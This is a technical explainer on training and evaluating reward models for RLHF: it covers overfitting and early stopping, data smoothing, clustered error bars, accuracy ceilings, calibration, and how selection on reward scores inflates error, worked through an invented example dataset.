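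Duplicates can bring overfitting forward, as in OpenAI's shuffled rankings, where one epoch showed the network the same responses several times.

OpenAI reported a rise in validation loss, while Singhal and colleagues reported accuracy. Multiplying every score by five can double the log loss without changing accuracy, so both teams could have seen the same kind of overfitting. InstructGPT's supervised models, which learned to imitate good answers, show why relying on one metric is risky. Their validation loss started to rise after one epoch, but human ratings kept improving with further training, and OpenAI trained them for 16 epochs.

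### An option compared only once

Zhu and colleagues trace overfitting to comparisons that are rare in the data. In their example, option A has a true reward of 1, while B and C each have a true reward of 0. Labellers compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C once.

A should win 73% of its comparisons with B and 73% of those with C. The 1,000 labels for A and B put A's lead over B close to its true value of 1, with a standard error of 0.07. A and C are compared only once, and C has a 27% chance of winning. If C wins, minimising the loss widens C's lead over A without limit, as in Luo and colleagues' similar design. If A wins, A's lead grows without limit, so the model ranks the two correctly but gives A a 100% chance of winning instead of 73%. In both cases, log loss on new comparisons of A and C is infinite.

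The risk grows with the number of rare options. If ten options like C are each compared with A once, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them beats A.

#### What one gradient step does

Suppose all three scores start at zero and training takes one gradient step on the average loss. Each option's score is then

score = α × (wins − losses) / (2n)

where α is the learning rate and n is the total number of comparisons. (Zhu and colleagues' version omits the division by 2n, which doesn't affect the order.) If A beats B 731 times out of 1,000 and C beats A, the net wins are 461 for A, 1 for C and −462 for B. The model ranks A first, even though C won their only comparison.

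The order remains right for a long time. This table follows the same example with a learning rate of 1.

| Gradient steps | A's lead over B | C's lead over A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| 6 | 0.96 | −0.48 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −0.41 |
| 600 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| No end | 1.00 | Infinite |

The reward model learns the common comparison almost completely in six steps, while C takes about 600 steps to overtake A. A developer who stops training between these points gets a good estimate for A and B and avoids choosing C because of a single label.

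However, the model has learned almost nothing about C. With only one comparison, C's net wins can only be 1 or −1, so one step puts it between A and B whatever its true reward. C would rank above B even if its true reward were −5, and below A even if its true reward were 5, which would make it beat A 98% of the time. Early stopping is a cautious choice here because it favours an option that has won many comparisons.

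After one training step, options also tend to rank higher if they appear often. An option with 600 wins and 400 losses ranks above one with 90 wins and 10 losses, because it has 200 net wins and the other has 80.

#### Common features come first

In a network, features take the place of options. Suppose exactly one response cites a source in 1% of pairs, and that response wins 90% of the time. Suppose also that exactly one response has a bulleted list in 50% of pairs, and that response wins 55% of the time. After one training step, each feature's weight is proportional to how often it appears in only one response, multiplied by the difference between its win and loss rates. This is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 for citations and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for lists. The model therefore gives lists about six times as much weight as citations, although the fully fitted weights would be about 2.2 for citations and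 0.2 for lists if the two features are unrelated.

Stopping very early can therefore leave a reward model dependent on common but weak cues, and length may be one of them. In Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, labellers preferred the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs. When the researchers' reward models were confidently wrong on training pairs, they also mostly favoured the longer response. But these predictions were averages over the second to fifth epochs, so training for longer did not remove this bias.

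### When a model can fit every label

A model can overfit even when no option is rare, because with enough features it can fit every training label, including the wrong ones on common kinds of pair. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues study this case in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025). Their results apply to a reward model whose features are fixed, because training its final layer amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences between paired responses.

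Wu and colleagues assume that there are at least as many features as examples and that the labels are partly random. Gradient descent then finds weights that fit every label and keeps scaling them up. They prove that:

- If training stops at the best moment, log loss on new data approaches its lowest possible value as the number of examples grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones.
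- If training never stops, log loss on new data grows without limit, and the predicted probabilities stay wrong by at least a fixed amount.
- In one class of problems, any model that fits all n labels has an error rate above the minimum by at least a constant divided by √(log n).

To halve that last bound, a developer would have to raise the number of examples to its fourth power, from 12,000 to about 20 million billion. The number needed grows far more slowly with early stopping.

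In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, log loss and error rate were both close to their minimum at a good stopping point. Both rose once the model fitted every label.

In the theorems, training stops when the training loss first falls to about the level that the true weights would give. Developers can't apply this rule directly because they don't know the true weights, but they can watch for a training loss that is too low for the amount of label noise. If labellers reverse 20% of obvious choices at random, even perfect scores have a loss of about 0.50 on the recorded labels, so a training loss well below that is a sign that the model has begun to memorise mistakes.

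#### How far this applies to reward models

The final layer of Llama 3 8B could memorise the invented dataset on its own, even though the dataset has 12,000 pairs and the layer has only 4,096 features, which doesn't meet the condition on the number of features. The six pairs in a ranking overlap, which makes them easier to fit together. If the features point in random directions, about 3,830 of them are enough to reproduce all 2,000 rankings, even if the labellers ranked the responses at random.

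The other assumptions are harder to meet. The theory requires independent examples with normally distributed features, and labels that follow the logistic formula. If the labels don't follow the formula, early stopping still brings log loss close to the best a linear model can achieve, but the guarantees for calibration and accuracy no longer hold. Developers also usually train the whole network, so the features change during training.

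The result for log loss probably carries over better than the result for accuracy. Once a model fits every label, scaling up its scores must eventually raise the log loss on new pairs, because some of its confident predictions will be wrong. Accuracy doesn't have to fall, since other researchers have proved that some models remain accurate after fitting every label. Wu and colleagues' lower bound on the error rate covers only one class of problems.

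### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues' alternative to stopping after one epoch is to change the labels as training proceeds. Each label starts as 1 for the response that the labeller chose. Their algorithm, iterative data smoothing, then repeats two steps:

1. Train the reward model for an epoch on the current labels.
2. Replace each label with (1 − β) × the current label + β × the model's predicted probability that the chosen response wins.

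They used β = 0.7 in their language-model experiments. Suppose that after one epoch the model gives the chosen response only a 30% chance of winning. The label falls from 1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, so the second epoch treats the pair almost as a tie. If the prediction stays at 30%, the next label is 0.36, which favours the other response. If the model instead gives the chosen response an 80% chance after the first epoch, the label falls only to 0.86. After three epochs, the original choice has a weight of less than 3% in any label, and the rest comes from the model's own predictions.

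Rare comparisons have little effect on the model during an epoch, so their labels move towards its predictions before it can learn them. The model learns common comparisons faster than their labels change. As with filtering, the drawback is that smoothing can weaken the labels that would correct the model's mistakes.

#### Where smoothing ends

In the smoothing algorithm as Zhu and colleagues state it, a label that favours A moves towards A's predicted chance of winning, and a label that favours B moves towards B's. Labels and predictions therefore approach each other and stop wherever they meet. The paper's proof that the process has only one resting point, at which every option has the same reward, does not apply to this algorithm, because its equations use a single value for both kinds of label and move it towards A's predicted chance in both cases. If the proof did apply, running smoothing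 for long enough would erase everything the model had learned.

For a linear model with small steps, one can work out where that is. Each step changes the weights θ by α times the average of (label − prediction) × feature difference, and changes each label by −β × (label − prediction). If the weights start at zero, then by the time labels and predictions meet,

θ = (α/β) × average of [(original label − final prediction) × feature difference]

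The same equation gives the weights that minimise the ordinary loss plus a penalty of β/(2α) times the sum of the squared weights, where α is the total effect of the learning rate between label updates. In this simple case, smoothing is equivalent to penalising large weights. A deep network with β = 0.7 is far from this case, so the result is only a guide to what smoothing does there.

#### The experiments

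Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on pairs from HH-RLHF. With the ordinary loss, test loss began to rise after one or two epochs. With smoothing, test loss kept falling until it levelled off.

For each method, they then trained a 125-million-parameter language model against the reward model checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. The true reward began to fall after a few thousand steps of reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising with the smoothed one. On a second dataset, of Reddit post summaries, ordinary training caused no large drop in accuracy, but the two methods still led to clearly different true rewards.

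In the experiments, a 6-billion-parameter reward model, rather than humans, generated the labels using the Bradley-Terry formula. The same model also served as the measure of true reward. The labels therefore varied randomly but contained no stable disagreement or shared mistakes, and replacing labels with predictions could do the most harm when those are present.

Zhu and colleagues also found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, because a bad update to the labels could damage the model. This step is a form of early stopping and may explain part of the steady fall in loss. The experiments did not include a weight penalty for comparison.

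### Weight penalties and limits on rewards

Wu and colleagues prove a general link between early stopping and weight penalties. They compare the weights reached by t steps of gradient descent from zero, with learning rate α, to the weights that minimise the loss plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where λ = 1/(αt). The two weight vectors are at most 45 degrees apart, and their lengths differ by a factor of at most about 3.4.

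The match can be much closer than that. The table returns to the case where C wins its only comparison with A.

| Method | A's lead over B | C's lead over A | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the loss fully | 1.00 | Infinite | C |
| Count each label as 99.9% certain | 1.00 | 6.9 | C |
| Limit scores to between −2 and 2 | 1.00 | 3.0 | C |
| Penalise weights with λ = 0.01 | 0.97 | −0.40 | A |
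| Stop after 100 steps at a learning rate of 1 | 1.00 | −0.41 | A |

Limiting the scores prevents infinite losses but leaves C in first place. Treating each label as slightly uncertain, as Cohere did when it set labels to 0.999 for its most reliable pairs, has the same effect. A weight penalty and early stopping both keep C's score close to zero, because a single comparison has too little influence to move it far.

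Limits are still useful alongside other methods. Pessimism, for example, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each score, but its guarantee holds only when rewards are bounded. A finite allowance can't correct an infinite score, and the pessimistic method also overfitted in Zhu and colleagues' simulations with unbounded rewards.

Early stopping takes less compute to tune than a weight penalty, because one training run covers every candidate stopping point, while each penalty strength requires a separate run. Reward models also start from a pretrained network, so a penalty that pulls their weights towards zero would damage what the network learned in pretraining. A developer could instead penalise distance from the starting weights, as Cohere sometimes does when fine-tuning language models.

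### A stopping procedure

One epoch is a sensible default, but a developer can check whether it suits the data.

1. Set aside some prompts for validation, with all their pairs, before training. Keep a separate test set as well, because the best of many checkpoints looks better on the validation data than it really is.
2. Choose the learning rate schedule for the length of the run. OpenAI reduced the learning rate to 10% of its initial value by the end of its single epoch. A two-epoch run stopped halfway would still have a high learning rate, so it's fairer to compare complete runs of one and two epochs.
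3. Evaluate the model about ten times per epoch, and always at the end of an epoch, since repetition starts there.
4. Record validation accuracy, log loss and the average size of the reward difference. Compare the training loss on new pairs in the first epoch with the loss when they return in the second. A sudden drop that doesn't appear in the validation loss is a sign of memorisation.
5. Stop when validation results have not improved for half an epoch, and go back to the best checkpoint.

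If 200 of the invented dataset's 2,000 prompts are held out for validation, one epoch over the rest takes about 28 updates in batches of 64 prompts, so the developer would evaluate every three updates. This adds roughly a third to the compute needed for training. The percentage increase would be much smaller with a larger training set.

#### When accuracy and log loss disagree

Accuracy and log loss are often best at different checkpoints. In this invented run, each checkpoint gives the response it scores higher the same probability in every pair. The last column shows the log loss after dividing each checkpoint's scores by the constant that minimises that loss.

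| Epochs | Accuracy | Probability given to favoured response | Log loss | Log loss after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 62% | 0.635 | 0.627 |
| 1 | 72% | 70% | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| 2 | 73% | 85% | 0.631 | 0.583 |
| 4 | 70% | 95% | 0.935 | 0.611 |

Before rescaling, log loss is lowest after one epoch, but accuracy is highest after two. The two measures disagree because the second epoch made the model overconfident. Dividing its scores by 1.74 corrects this and gives the lowest loss in the table. By the fourth epoch the rescaled loss has risen too, so the model is ranking responses less reliably, which rescaling cannot fix.

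For best-of-N selection, the developer can compare checkpoints by accuracy or rescaled loss. Before using the rescaled second checkpoint for reinforcement learning, it's worth checking that its overconfidence is uniform across kinds of prompt, by calculating the rescaled loss for each kind separately with the same constant.

The one-point gain in accuracy may also be noise. If the two checkpoints disagree on 10% of 1,200 validation pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 0.9 points, even before allowing for shared prompts and labellers. When the results are this close, the earlier checkpoint is the safer choice because it has had less chance to memorise labels. If the decision justifies the cost, the developer can use each checkpoint to select responses to new prompts, or to train a policy that writes them, and ask people which responses they prefer.

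## Estimating the error from held-out comparisons

After training a reward model, developers usually estimate how often it will be wrong on new comparisons by testing it on labelled pairs held out from training. This estimate depends on which pairs they hold out, and it can look much more precise than it is.

### Splitting the data

The simplest split randomly assigns 80% of the invented dataset's 12,000 pairs to training and the other 2,400 to the test set. But each prompt has six pairs, so about 99.97% of test pairs share a prompt with at least one training pair. The chance that the other five pairs from a test pair's prompt are all in the test set too is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

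Training pairs can reveal the labels of test pairs. Suppose a labeller ranked four responses in the order A, B, C, D, and each pair independently had an 80% chance of going into the training set. If A–B and B–C are both in the training set, their labels imply that A beats C. The chance of this is 64%. The chance that the B–D label can be inferred is also 64%, and for A–D it is 89% because several chains lead from A to D. The labels for neighbours, such as A–B, never follow from the others. On average, 36% of test labels follow from training labels.

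A reward model that has memorised its training labels must also rank these test pairs correctly. If it ranked 70% of the remaining test pairs correctly, it would score 81% overall, and the extra 11 percentage points would not carry over to new prompts.

To avoid this, the developer should split the data by whatever will be new when the model is in use. If the model will score responses to new prompts, all six pairs from a prompt should go on the same side of the split, along with those from any near-duplicate prompts. OpenAI split by user for InstructGPT, which is stricter.

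#### Grouped cross-validation

Holding out 200 prompts leaves a small test set. Cross-validation uses the data more fully by dividing it into parts, called folds. For each fold, a separate model is trained on the other folds and tested on that one, so every pair is used for testing once. Grouped cross-validation keeps all pairs from the same prompt, or from the same labeller, in one fold.

| Folds | Each model trains on | Each model's test set | What the average estimates |
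|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, by prompt | 1,800 prompts | 200 prompts from the same 20 labellers | Accuracy on new prompts from familiar labellers |
| Five, by labeller | 1,600 prompts from 16 labellers | 400 prompts from the other four | Accuracy on new prompts from new labellers |

The models in the second row are tested on new labellers and also have less training data, so the difference between the two averages reflects both. A cleaner design holds out four labellers and also 20 prompts from each of the other 16. One model is trained on the remaining 1,280 prompts, then tested on new prompts from both groups of labellers. Ouyang and colleagues made this type of comparison and found a gap of 2.8 points between training and held-out labellers, but the gap isolates the effect of the labellers only if the models had not trained on the prompts used for either figure.

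Cross-validation estimates the accuracy of models trained on part of the data, so it usually slightly underestimates the accuracy of a final model trained on all of it. Training five or ten models takes a lot of compute, so a single split may be the only practical choice for a large reward model.

### Putting an interval around the result

Suppose a reward model ranks 840 of the 1,200 pairs from 200 held-out prompts correctly, for an accuracy of 70%. The usual standard error of 1.3 percentage points treats the pairs as independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for language model tests whose questions come in related groups. If n is the number of pairs and each pair scores 1 or 0,

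standard error² = (1/n²) × sum over clusters of [sum over the cluster's pairs of (score − average score)]²

The formula sums the deviations within each cluster before squaring, so a cluster in which the model does unusually well or badly throughout raises the standard error. If all clusters are the same size, the standard error is the standard deviation of the clusters' accuracies divided by the square root of the number of clusters. For 20 such clusters, each a single labeller, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points, the standard error is 2.3 points. The same formula works for log loss, with each pair's loss as its score.

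Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three public tests. Each cluster contains the questions about one passage in DROP and RACE-H, or the translations of one question in MGSM.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
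| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but measures performance less precisely. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for clustered and paired analysis of language model evaluations, which uses decades-old statistical methods.

#### Prompts or labellers?

The developer has to decide what counts as a cluster. This table gives standard errors in percentage points, using the correlations assumed earlier for test pairs, 0.2 within a prompt and 0.02 between a labeller's prompts.

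| Clusters | 200 held-out prompts | Cross-validation over all 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Prompts | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Labellers | 2.3 | 1.6 |

With ten times as many prompts, the interval clustered by prompt becomes far too narrow because it ignores differences between labellers. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide mainly for economists, describes a cautious rule of thumb of clustering at whichever level gives the largest standard error.

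Clustering by prompt is correct if the developer only cares about these 20 labellers. If they are a sample from a larger population, the interval should also account for the variation from hiring a different 20. A wider interval does not remove the bias from testing a model on the same people whose labels it trained on. The model may do worse on everyone else, and measuring how much worse requires held-out labellers.

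#### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data at hand. To respect the clusters, it draws whole labellers instead of individual pairs:

1. Draw 20 labellers at random from the original 20, with replacement. On average, seven of the originals will be missing and some of the others will appear more than once.
2. Collect all their test pairs, counting a labeller's pairs twice if that labeller came up twice.
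3. Calculate the reward model's accuracy on this collection.
4. Repeat this 9,999 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average. It's more useful for quantities whose standard error has no simple formula, such as log loss after rescaling. The bootstrap keeps the reward model fixed, so its interval doesn't cover how much the model would change with different training data.

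A more careful version, the bootstrap-t, also calculates a clustered standard error for each collection. It divides the difference between the new accuracy and the original one by that standard error, and uses the spread of these ratios in place of the usual 1.96. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, studied tests with 5 to 30 clusters. Standard methods could reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, which means that a standard 95% interval would cover the truth only 90% of the time. The bootstrap-t brought the rejection rate back to 5%.

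#### When several people label the same prompts

Clustering by labeller is enough for the invented dataset because each prompt has only one labeller. In a dataset such as MultiPref, where four people judge each pair, two labels may come from different people but concern the same prompt. Two-way clustering allows for both kinds of link:

variance = variance clustered by prompt + variance clustered by labeller − variance clustered by both

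The last term groups only labels that share both the prompt and the labeller, and subtracting it avoids counting those links twice. If the three standard errors are 1.8, 2.3 and 1.5 points, the combined one is √(1.8² + 2.3² − 1.5²) = 2.5 points. In the invented dataset, the first and last terms are equal, which leaves only the labeller term. In small samples the total can be negative, and dropping the last term prevents this.

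The bootstrap also has a two-way version. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes resampling the rows and columns of a table separately and keeping the entries where they meet. Here the rows would be prompts and the columns labellers. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, extend the idea to any number of factors. Their method gives each prompt and each labeller a random weight, such as 0 or 2, and weights each comparison by the product of the two.

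No exact bootstrap exists for data of this kind. Owen and Eckles' method tends to overstate the variance, at most threefold when there are two factors. Resampling individual observations understates the variance, and can do so by far more. For 100 million Netflix film ratings, it would understate the contribution of differences between films by a factor of about 56,200.

#### Why 20 labellers are few

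The formulas for clustered standard errors rely on many clusters, but MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed minimum. In very favourable cases, results with 20 clusters can be fairly reliable if one uses the t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom. In unfavourable cases, 200 clusters can be too few. Using the t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom replaces 1.96 with 2.09, which widens the interval in the example from 65.4–74.6% to 65.1–74.9%.

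The invented dataset is favourable in one respect, since every labeller judged the same number of pairs. Statistical tests can be much less reliable when one labeller does half the work. MacKinnon and colleagues cite simulations in which one cluster held half of the sample and tests meant to be wrong 5% of the time were wrong nearly 50% of the time, even with 201 clusters.

A simple check is to leave out each labeller in turn and recalculate the accuracy. If the model is right on only 40% of one person's pairs, omitting that person raises the overall accuracy from 70% to 71.6%. If omitting one person changes the accuracy much more than this, the result depends heavily on that person.

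#### Reward models that give varying verdicts

A generative reward model may prefer different responses when run twice on the same pair. Averaging several runs removes some of this randomness. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two runs per question cut the variance of the estimated accuracy by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds in this example, because the questions themselves are a limited sample. Repeated runs on one pair belong to one cluster and don't count as extra pairs.

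Miller advises against making the model's output less random just to get a steadier score. Doing so can change the average score and can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

### Allowing for the choice of checkpoint

The checkpoint with the best validation score is probably ahead partly by luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally accurate, and the errors in their measured accuracies are independent and normally distributed. The highest score will be too high by 1.54 standard errors on average, which is 3.5 points if the standard error is 2.3 points.

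Checkpoints from one training run tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the bias. A correlation of ρ between their errors multiplies the bias by √(1 − ρ).

| Number of checkpoints | Average bias with independent errors | With a correlation of 0.5 | With a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

If two checkpoints are each 70% accurate and disagree on 10% of pairs, their results on individual pairs (correct or incorrect) have a correlation of 0.76, so realistic figures probably lie between the last two columns. The figures would be smaller if one checkpoint were clearly better than the rest, because it would then usually score highest due to its better accuracy rather than chance.

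The remedy is a third split. For example, the developer could train on 1,600 prompts, choose the checkpoint on 200 and measure its accuracy on the last 200. The developer runs the final test only after making every other decision, including the learning rate and any rescaling of the scores. If the developer adjusts the model after a disappointing test result, the test set becomes a second validation set. With cross-validation, each model needs its own validation prompts, taken from its training folds.

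When two models are tested on the same pairs, Miller recommends analysing the difference between their scores on each pair. The earlier comparison of two checkpoints used this method, and its standard error was 0.9 points; treating the two results as independent would have given 1.9. Both figures ignore clustering, but the clustered formula also applies to differences.

### Comparing accuracy with its ceiling

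No model can match every label when labellers disagree with each other, so an accuracy of 70% is not necessarily poor. The accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach against the label of one randomly drawn labeller. A developer can narrow down this ceiling by measuring how often two random labellers agree.

Let p be the share of labellers who prefer the more popular response in a pair, so p is at least ½. A model does best by always choosing that response, which matches a random labeller's choice with probability p. The ceiling on accuracy is therefore the average of p over all pairs. Two random labellers agree on a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)².

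This agreement probability is never higher than p, because

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1) ≥ 0

The ceiling is therefore at least the average agreement rate, A. For the upper limit, let u = 2p − 1, which is the lead of the more popular response. Then the probability of agreement is (1 + u²)/2, so the average of u² is 2A − 1. The average of u cannot exceed the square root of the average of u², and the ceiling is (1 + average u)/2. Together,

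A ≤ ceiling ≤ ½ + √[(A − ½)/2]

Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labellers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, which puts the ceiling on accuracy between 72.6% and 83.6%. Their reward models predicted the preferences of held-out groups of these labellers with 69.6% accuracy, which could be anywhere from 3 to 14 points below the ceiling.

The ceiling is at its lower limit, 72.6%, if labellers are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. It is at its upper limit, 83.6%, if they split 83.6 to 16.4 on every pair. Three labels per pair aren't enough to distinguish these cases, because all three labellers would agree on 59% of pairs in both. Four are enough, because the labellers would split two against two on 21% of pairs in the first case and 11% in the second.

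The agreement rate must come from the same kinds of pairs and people as the test labels. The unscreened labellers OpenAI hired separately agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, which would put the ceiling between 77.3% and 86.9%. A high ceiling also does not prove that the labels are good. If labellers all overlook the same sort of error, they agree more often, and a model can reach the ceiling by overlooking it too.

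### Correcting accuracy for label noise

A related calculation estimates how often the model agrees with what labellers would choose after careful thought. Suppose labels have a constant flip rate e, unrelated to the model's predictions. If the model's true accuracy is a, it matches a recorded label when it is right and the label is correct, or when both are wrong:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

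Solving for a gives

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

This is a special case of Rogan and Gladen's 1978 correction, which allows the two kinds of error to have different rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the general correction to language models that judge responses in place of humans.

If all disagreement between InstructGPT's labellers comes from random flips, two labellers agree when neither or both of their labels are flipped. With a flip probability of e, their 72.6% agreement rate gives (1 − e)² + e² = 0.726, so e is about 0.164. Correcting the reward model's observed accuracy of 69.6% for these flips gives (0.696 − 0.164)/(1 − 0.328), or about 79%.

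That figure depends on assumptions that often fail:

- **Every pair has a right answer.** If labellers are instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the same data imply that the model is right on 93% of the unanimous pairs, and the others have no right answer.
- **The model's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers' mistakes.** A reward model learns from its labellers, so it may share their blind spots. If it repeated every labelling error, its true accuracy would be only 53%. If it were right on every mislabelled pair, the figure would be 86%.
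- **The flip rate is accurate.** An e of 0.1 gives a corrected accuracy of 74.5%, an e of 0.25 gives 89%, and anything above 0.304 gives more than 100%.

The correction also widens the interval, because dividing by 1 − 2e raises the standard error from 2.3 to 3.5 points. If the developer estimated e by having experts carefully relabel 200 pairs, uncertainty about e would raise the standard error further, to about 4.1 points, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 71% to 87%. It's best to report the observed accuracy first, then the corrected figure as an estimate that holds under stated assumptions.

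#### Using a language model to label the test set

Lee and colleagues' method could also reduce the need for human test labels. A language model would label a large test set, and humans would label a smaller calibration set to measure two error rates for the language model, namely how often it agrees with the reward model when a human would not, and how often it disagrees with the reward model when a human would agree.

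Suppose the reward model's true accuracy is 70% and the judge's error rates are 30% and 10%, the values in Lee and colleagues' main illustration. By their variance formula, a 95% interval 10 points wide would require about 540 human labels, split equally between the two cases, even with unlimited labels from the judge. Measuring accuracy directly from human labels would require only about 320. If both error rates were 10%, using the judge would require about a fifth fewer human labels than measuring accuracy directly. An automated judge therefore has to be quite accurate to be worth using here. Lee and colleagues also identify conditions under which human labels alone give the better estimate.

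Their method treats human labels as the truth and leaves disagreement between people for future work.

### Checking calibration

Sorting the test pairs into bins by predicted probability might give this invented result, which is typical of an overconfident model:

| Average predicted probability | How often labellers chose the favoured response |
|---|---|
| 55% | 54% |
| 65% | 62% |
| 75% | 70% |
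| 85% | 78% |
| 95% | 86% |

But a perfectly calibrated model would give the same result if 10% of the test labels were flipped at random, so the table alone can't distinguish overconfidence from label noise. If the training labels are equally noisy, the model should have learned the lower probabilities, and the pattern suggests overconfidence. If the test labels are noisier than the training labels, perhaps because less experienced people supplied them, the model may be well calibrated.

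Many developers summarise such a table by the average size of the gap between its two columns. This average is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because chance moves each bin up or down. With 1,200 independent pairs spread evenly over these five bins, it would be about 2 points for such a model, and higher if the pairs were clustered. Developers who rescale the scores to correct overconfidence should fit the scaling constant on the validation set and use the test set to check whether the correction worked.

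### Reporting results for groups

A reward model can have high overall accuracy while relying on a shortcut such as response length. Suppose labellers prefer the longer response in 60% of test pairs, within the range Singhal and colleagues found in their datasets. A reward model might be right on 90% of the pairs where the longer response won and 52.5% of those where the shorter one won. Its overall accuracy is 75%, but it does little better than chance when the shorter response won. Accuracy by type of prompt is also useful, particularly for rare types with serious consequences, such as medical questions.

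Small groups give imprecise results. If the 200 test prompts fall into ten types of 20 prompts each, accuracy for one type has a standard error of about 5.9 points, so its 95% interval is nearly 12 points either way. If the model is equally accurate on all ten types, the lowest-scoring type will appear about 9 points below its true accuracy, for the same reason that the best of ten checkpoints looks better than it is. A developer should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results, and collect new pairs for any group that looks bad before concluding that the model fails there.

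The same caution applies to individual labellers. The accuracies of the 20 labellers in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 10.4 points, but most of that variation is due to chance. The true standard deviation would be 6.5 points under the correlations assumed in that example.

### Estimates that need fewer held-out labels

Some methods are meant to estimate the error without a test set. The easiest is to use the running loss from the first epoch, but this loss covers only labellers in the training data and averages over earlier, less trained versions of the model.

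#### Stability and PAC-Bayes bounds

A theoretical bound on the error is the training error plus an allowance for the generalisation gap. In some bounds, such as the one by Li and colleagues, the allowance comes from algorithmic stability. In PAC-Bayes bounds, it grows with the KL divergence between two probability distributions, one fixed before seeing the data and one that may depend on it.

Zhou and colleagues combine the two for training methods that choose which pairs to use at each step. The distribution fixed in advance picks pairs uniformly, and the other may favour pairs that seem more informative. Leaving out an unspecified constant, their bound on the average gap is at least

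[KL divergence + log(1/δ)] × M / √n

where M is the largest possible loss, n is the number of independent items and δ is the probability that the bound fails, which must be below 1/n. If one treats the 2,000 rankings in the invented dataset as 2,000 independent items, takes M as 1 and samples uniformly, the allowance is at least 17 percentage points before multiplying by the constant. If each of 2,000 training steps instead drew from only half of the pairs, the KL divergence would reach 1,386 and the allowance would be about 180 times as large.

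Zhou and colleagues' results for gradient descent also assume a convex loss, where any path downhill leads to the lowest point. This holds for a linear reward model but not for a deep network. Their theory also requires independent items, and the bounds that Zhang and Amini survey for dependent data become useless once pairs that share a labeller count as dependent. For data with an irregular structure, one can follow Zhang and Amini and replace the fractional chromatic number with one plus the largest number of other pairs that any pair is dependent on. This is easier to count but never gives a tighter bound.

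These bounds can show how the gap should shrink with more data and why unstable training is risky, but a developer can't use them to report an error rate for a neural reward model.

#### Extrapolating the learning curve

A learning curve shows how accuracy on held-out pairs changes with the amount of training data. Extending the curve predicts the accuracy a larger training set would give before anyone pays to label it. Measuring the points on the curve still requires labelled held-out pairs.

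Suppose a developer trains reward models on 250, 500 and 1,000 prompts from the invented dataset and measures accuracies of about 65.5%, 68% and 70.3%. Two curves fit these results almost equally well. In their formulas, n is the number of prompts and accuracy is a fraction.

| Training prompts | 0.75 − 1.5/√n | 0.80 − 0.72/n^0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 500 | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| 1,000 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
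| 8,000 | 73.3% | 74.7% |
| Unlimited | 75% | 80% |

The curves differ by at most 0.2 points over the measured range, much less than the standard error, so we can't tell from the data which is right. Their predictions for 8,000 prompts are still fairly close, so the method is useful for deciding whether to collect a few times more data. It can't be used to estimate the best accuracy possible with unlimited data.

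The forecast also assumes that the dataset keeps growing as it did over the measured range. If the developer drew all three training sets from the same 20 labellers, the curve shows the benefit of having those people label more prompts. Hiring new labellers could help more than the curve predicts, especially if the test comparisons come from people who labelled none of the training data.

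## Testing whether the error estimate holds for the responses a trained policy produces

Reinforcement learning changes the policy (the language model in training) so that its responses score higher and become less like those in the held-out test. Some of the new responses score well because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. An error estimate that is accurate for the held-out responses can therefore be badly wrong for the new ones.

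### Why high scores attract errors

Picking responses by score causes this problem even if the policy stays the same. Suppose the true rewards of the responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation to each. It then ranks 75% of random pairs in the right order. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses, that response's score is on average 2.5 above the mean, but its true reward is only 1.25 above the mean because half of the difference is error. On pairs of responses picked this way, the reward model's accuracy is about 66%, although a test on random pairs would still give 75%.

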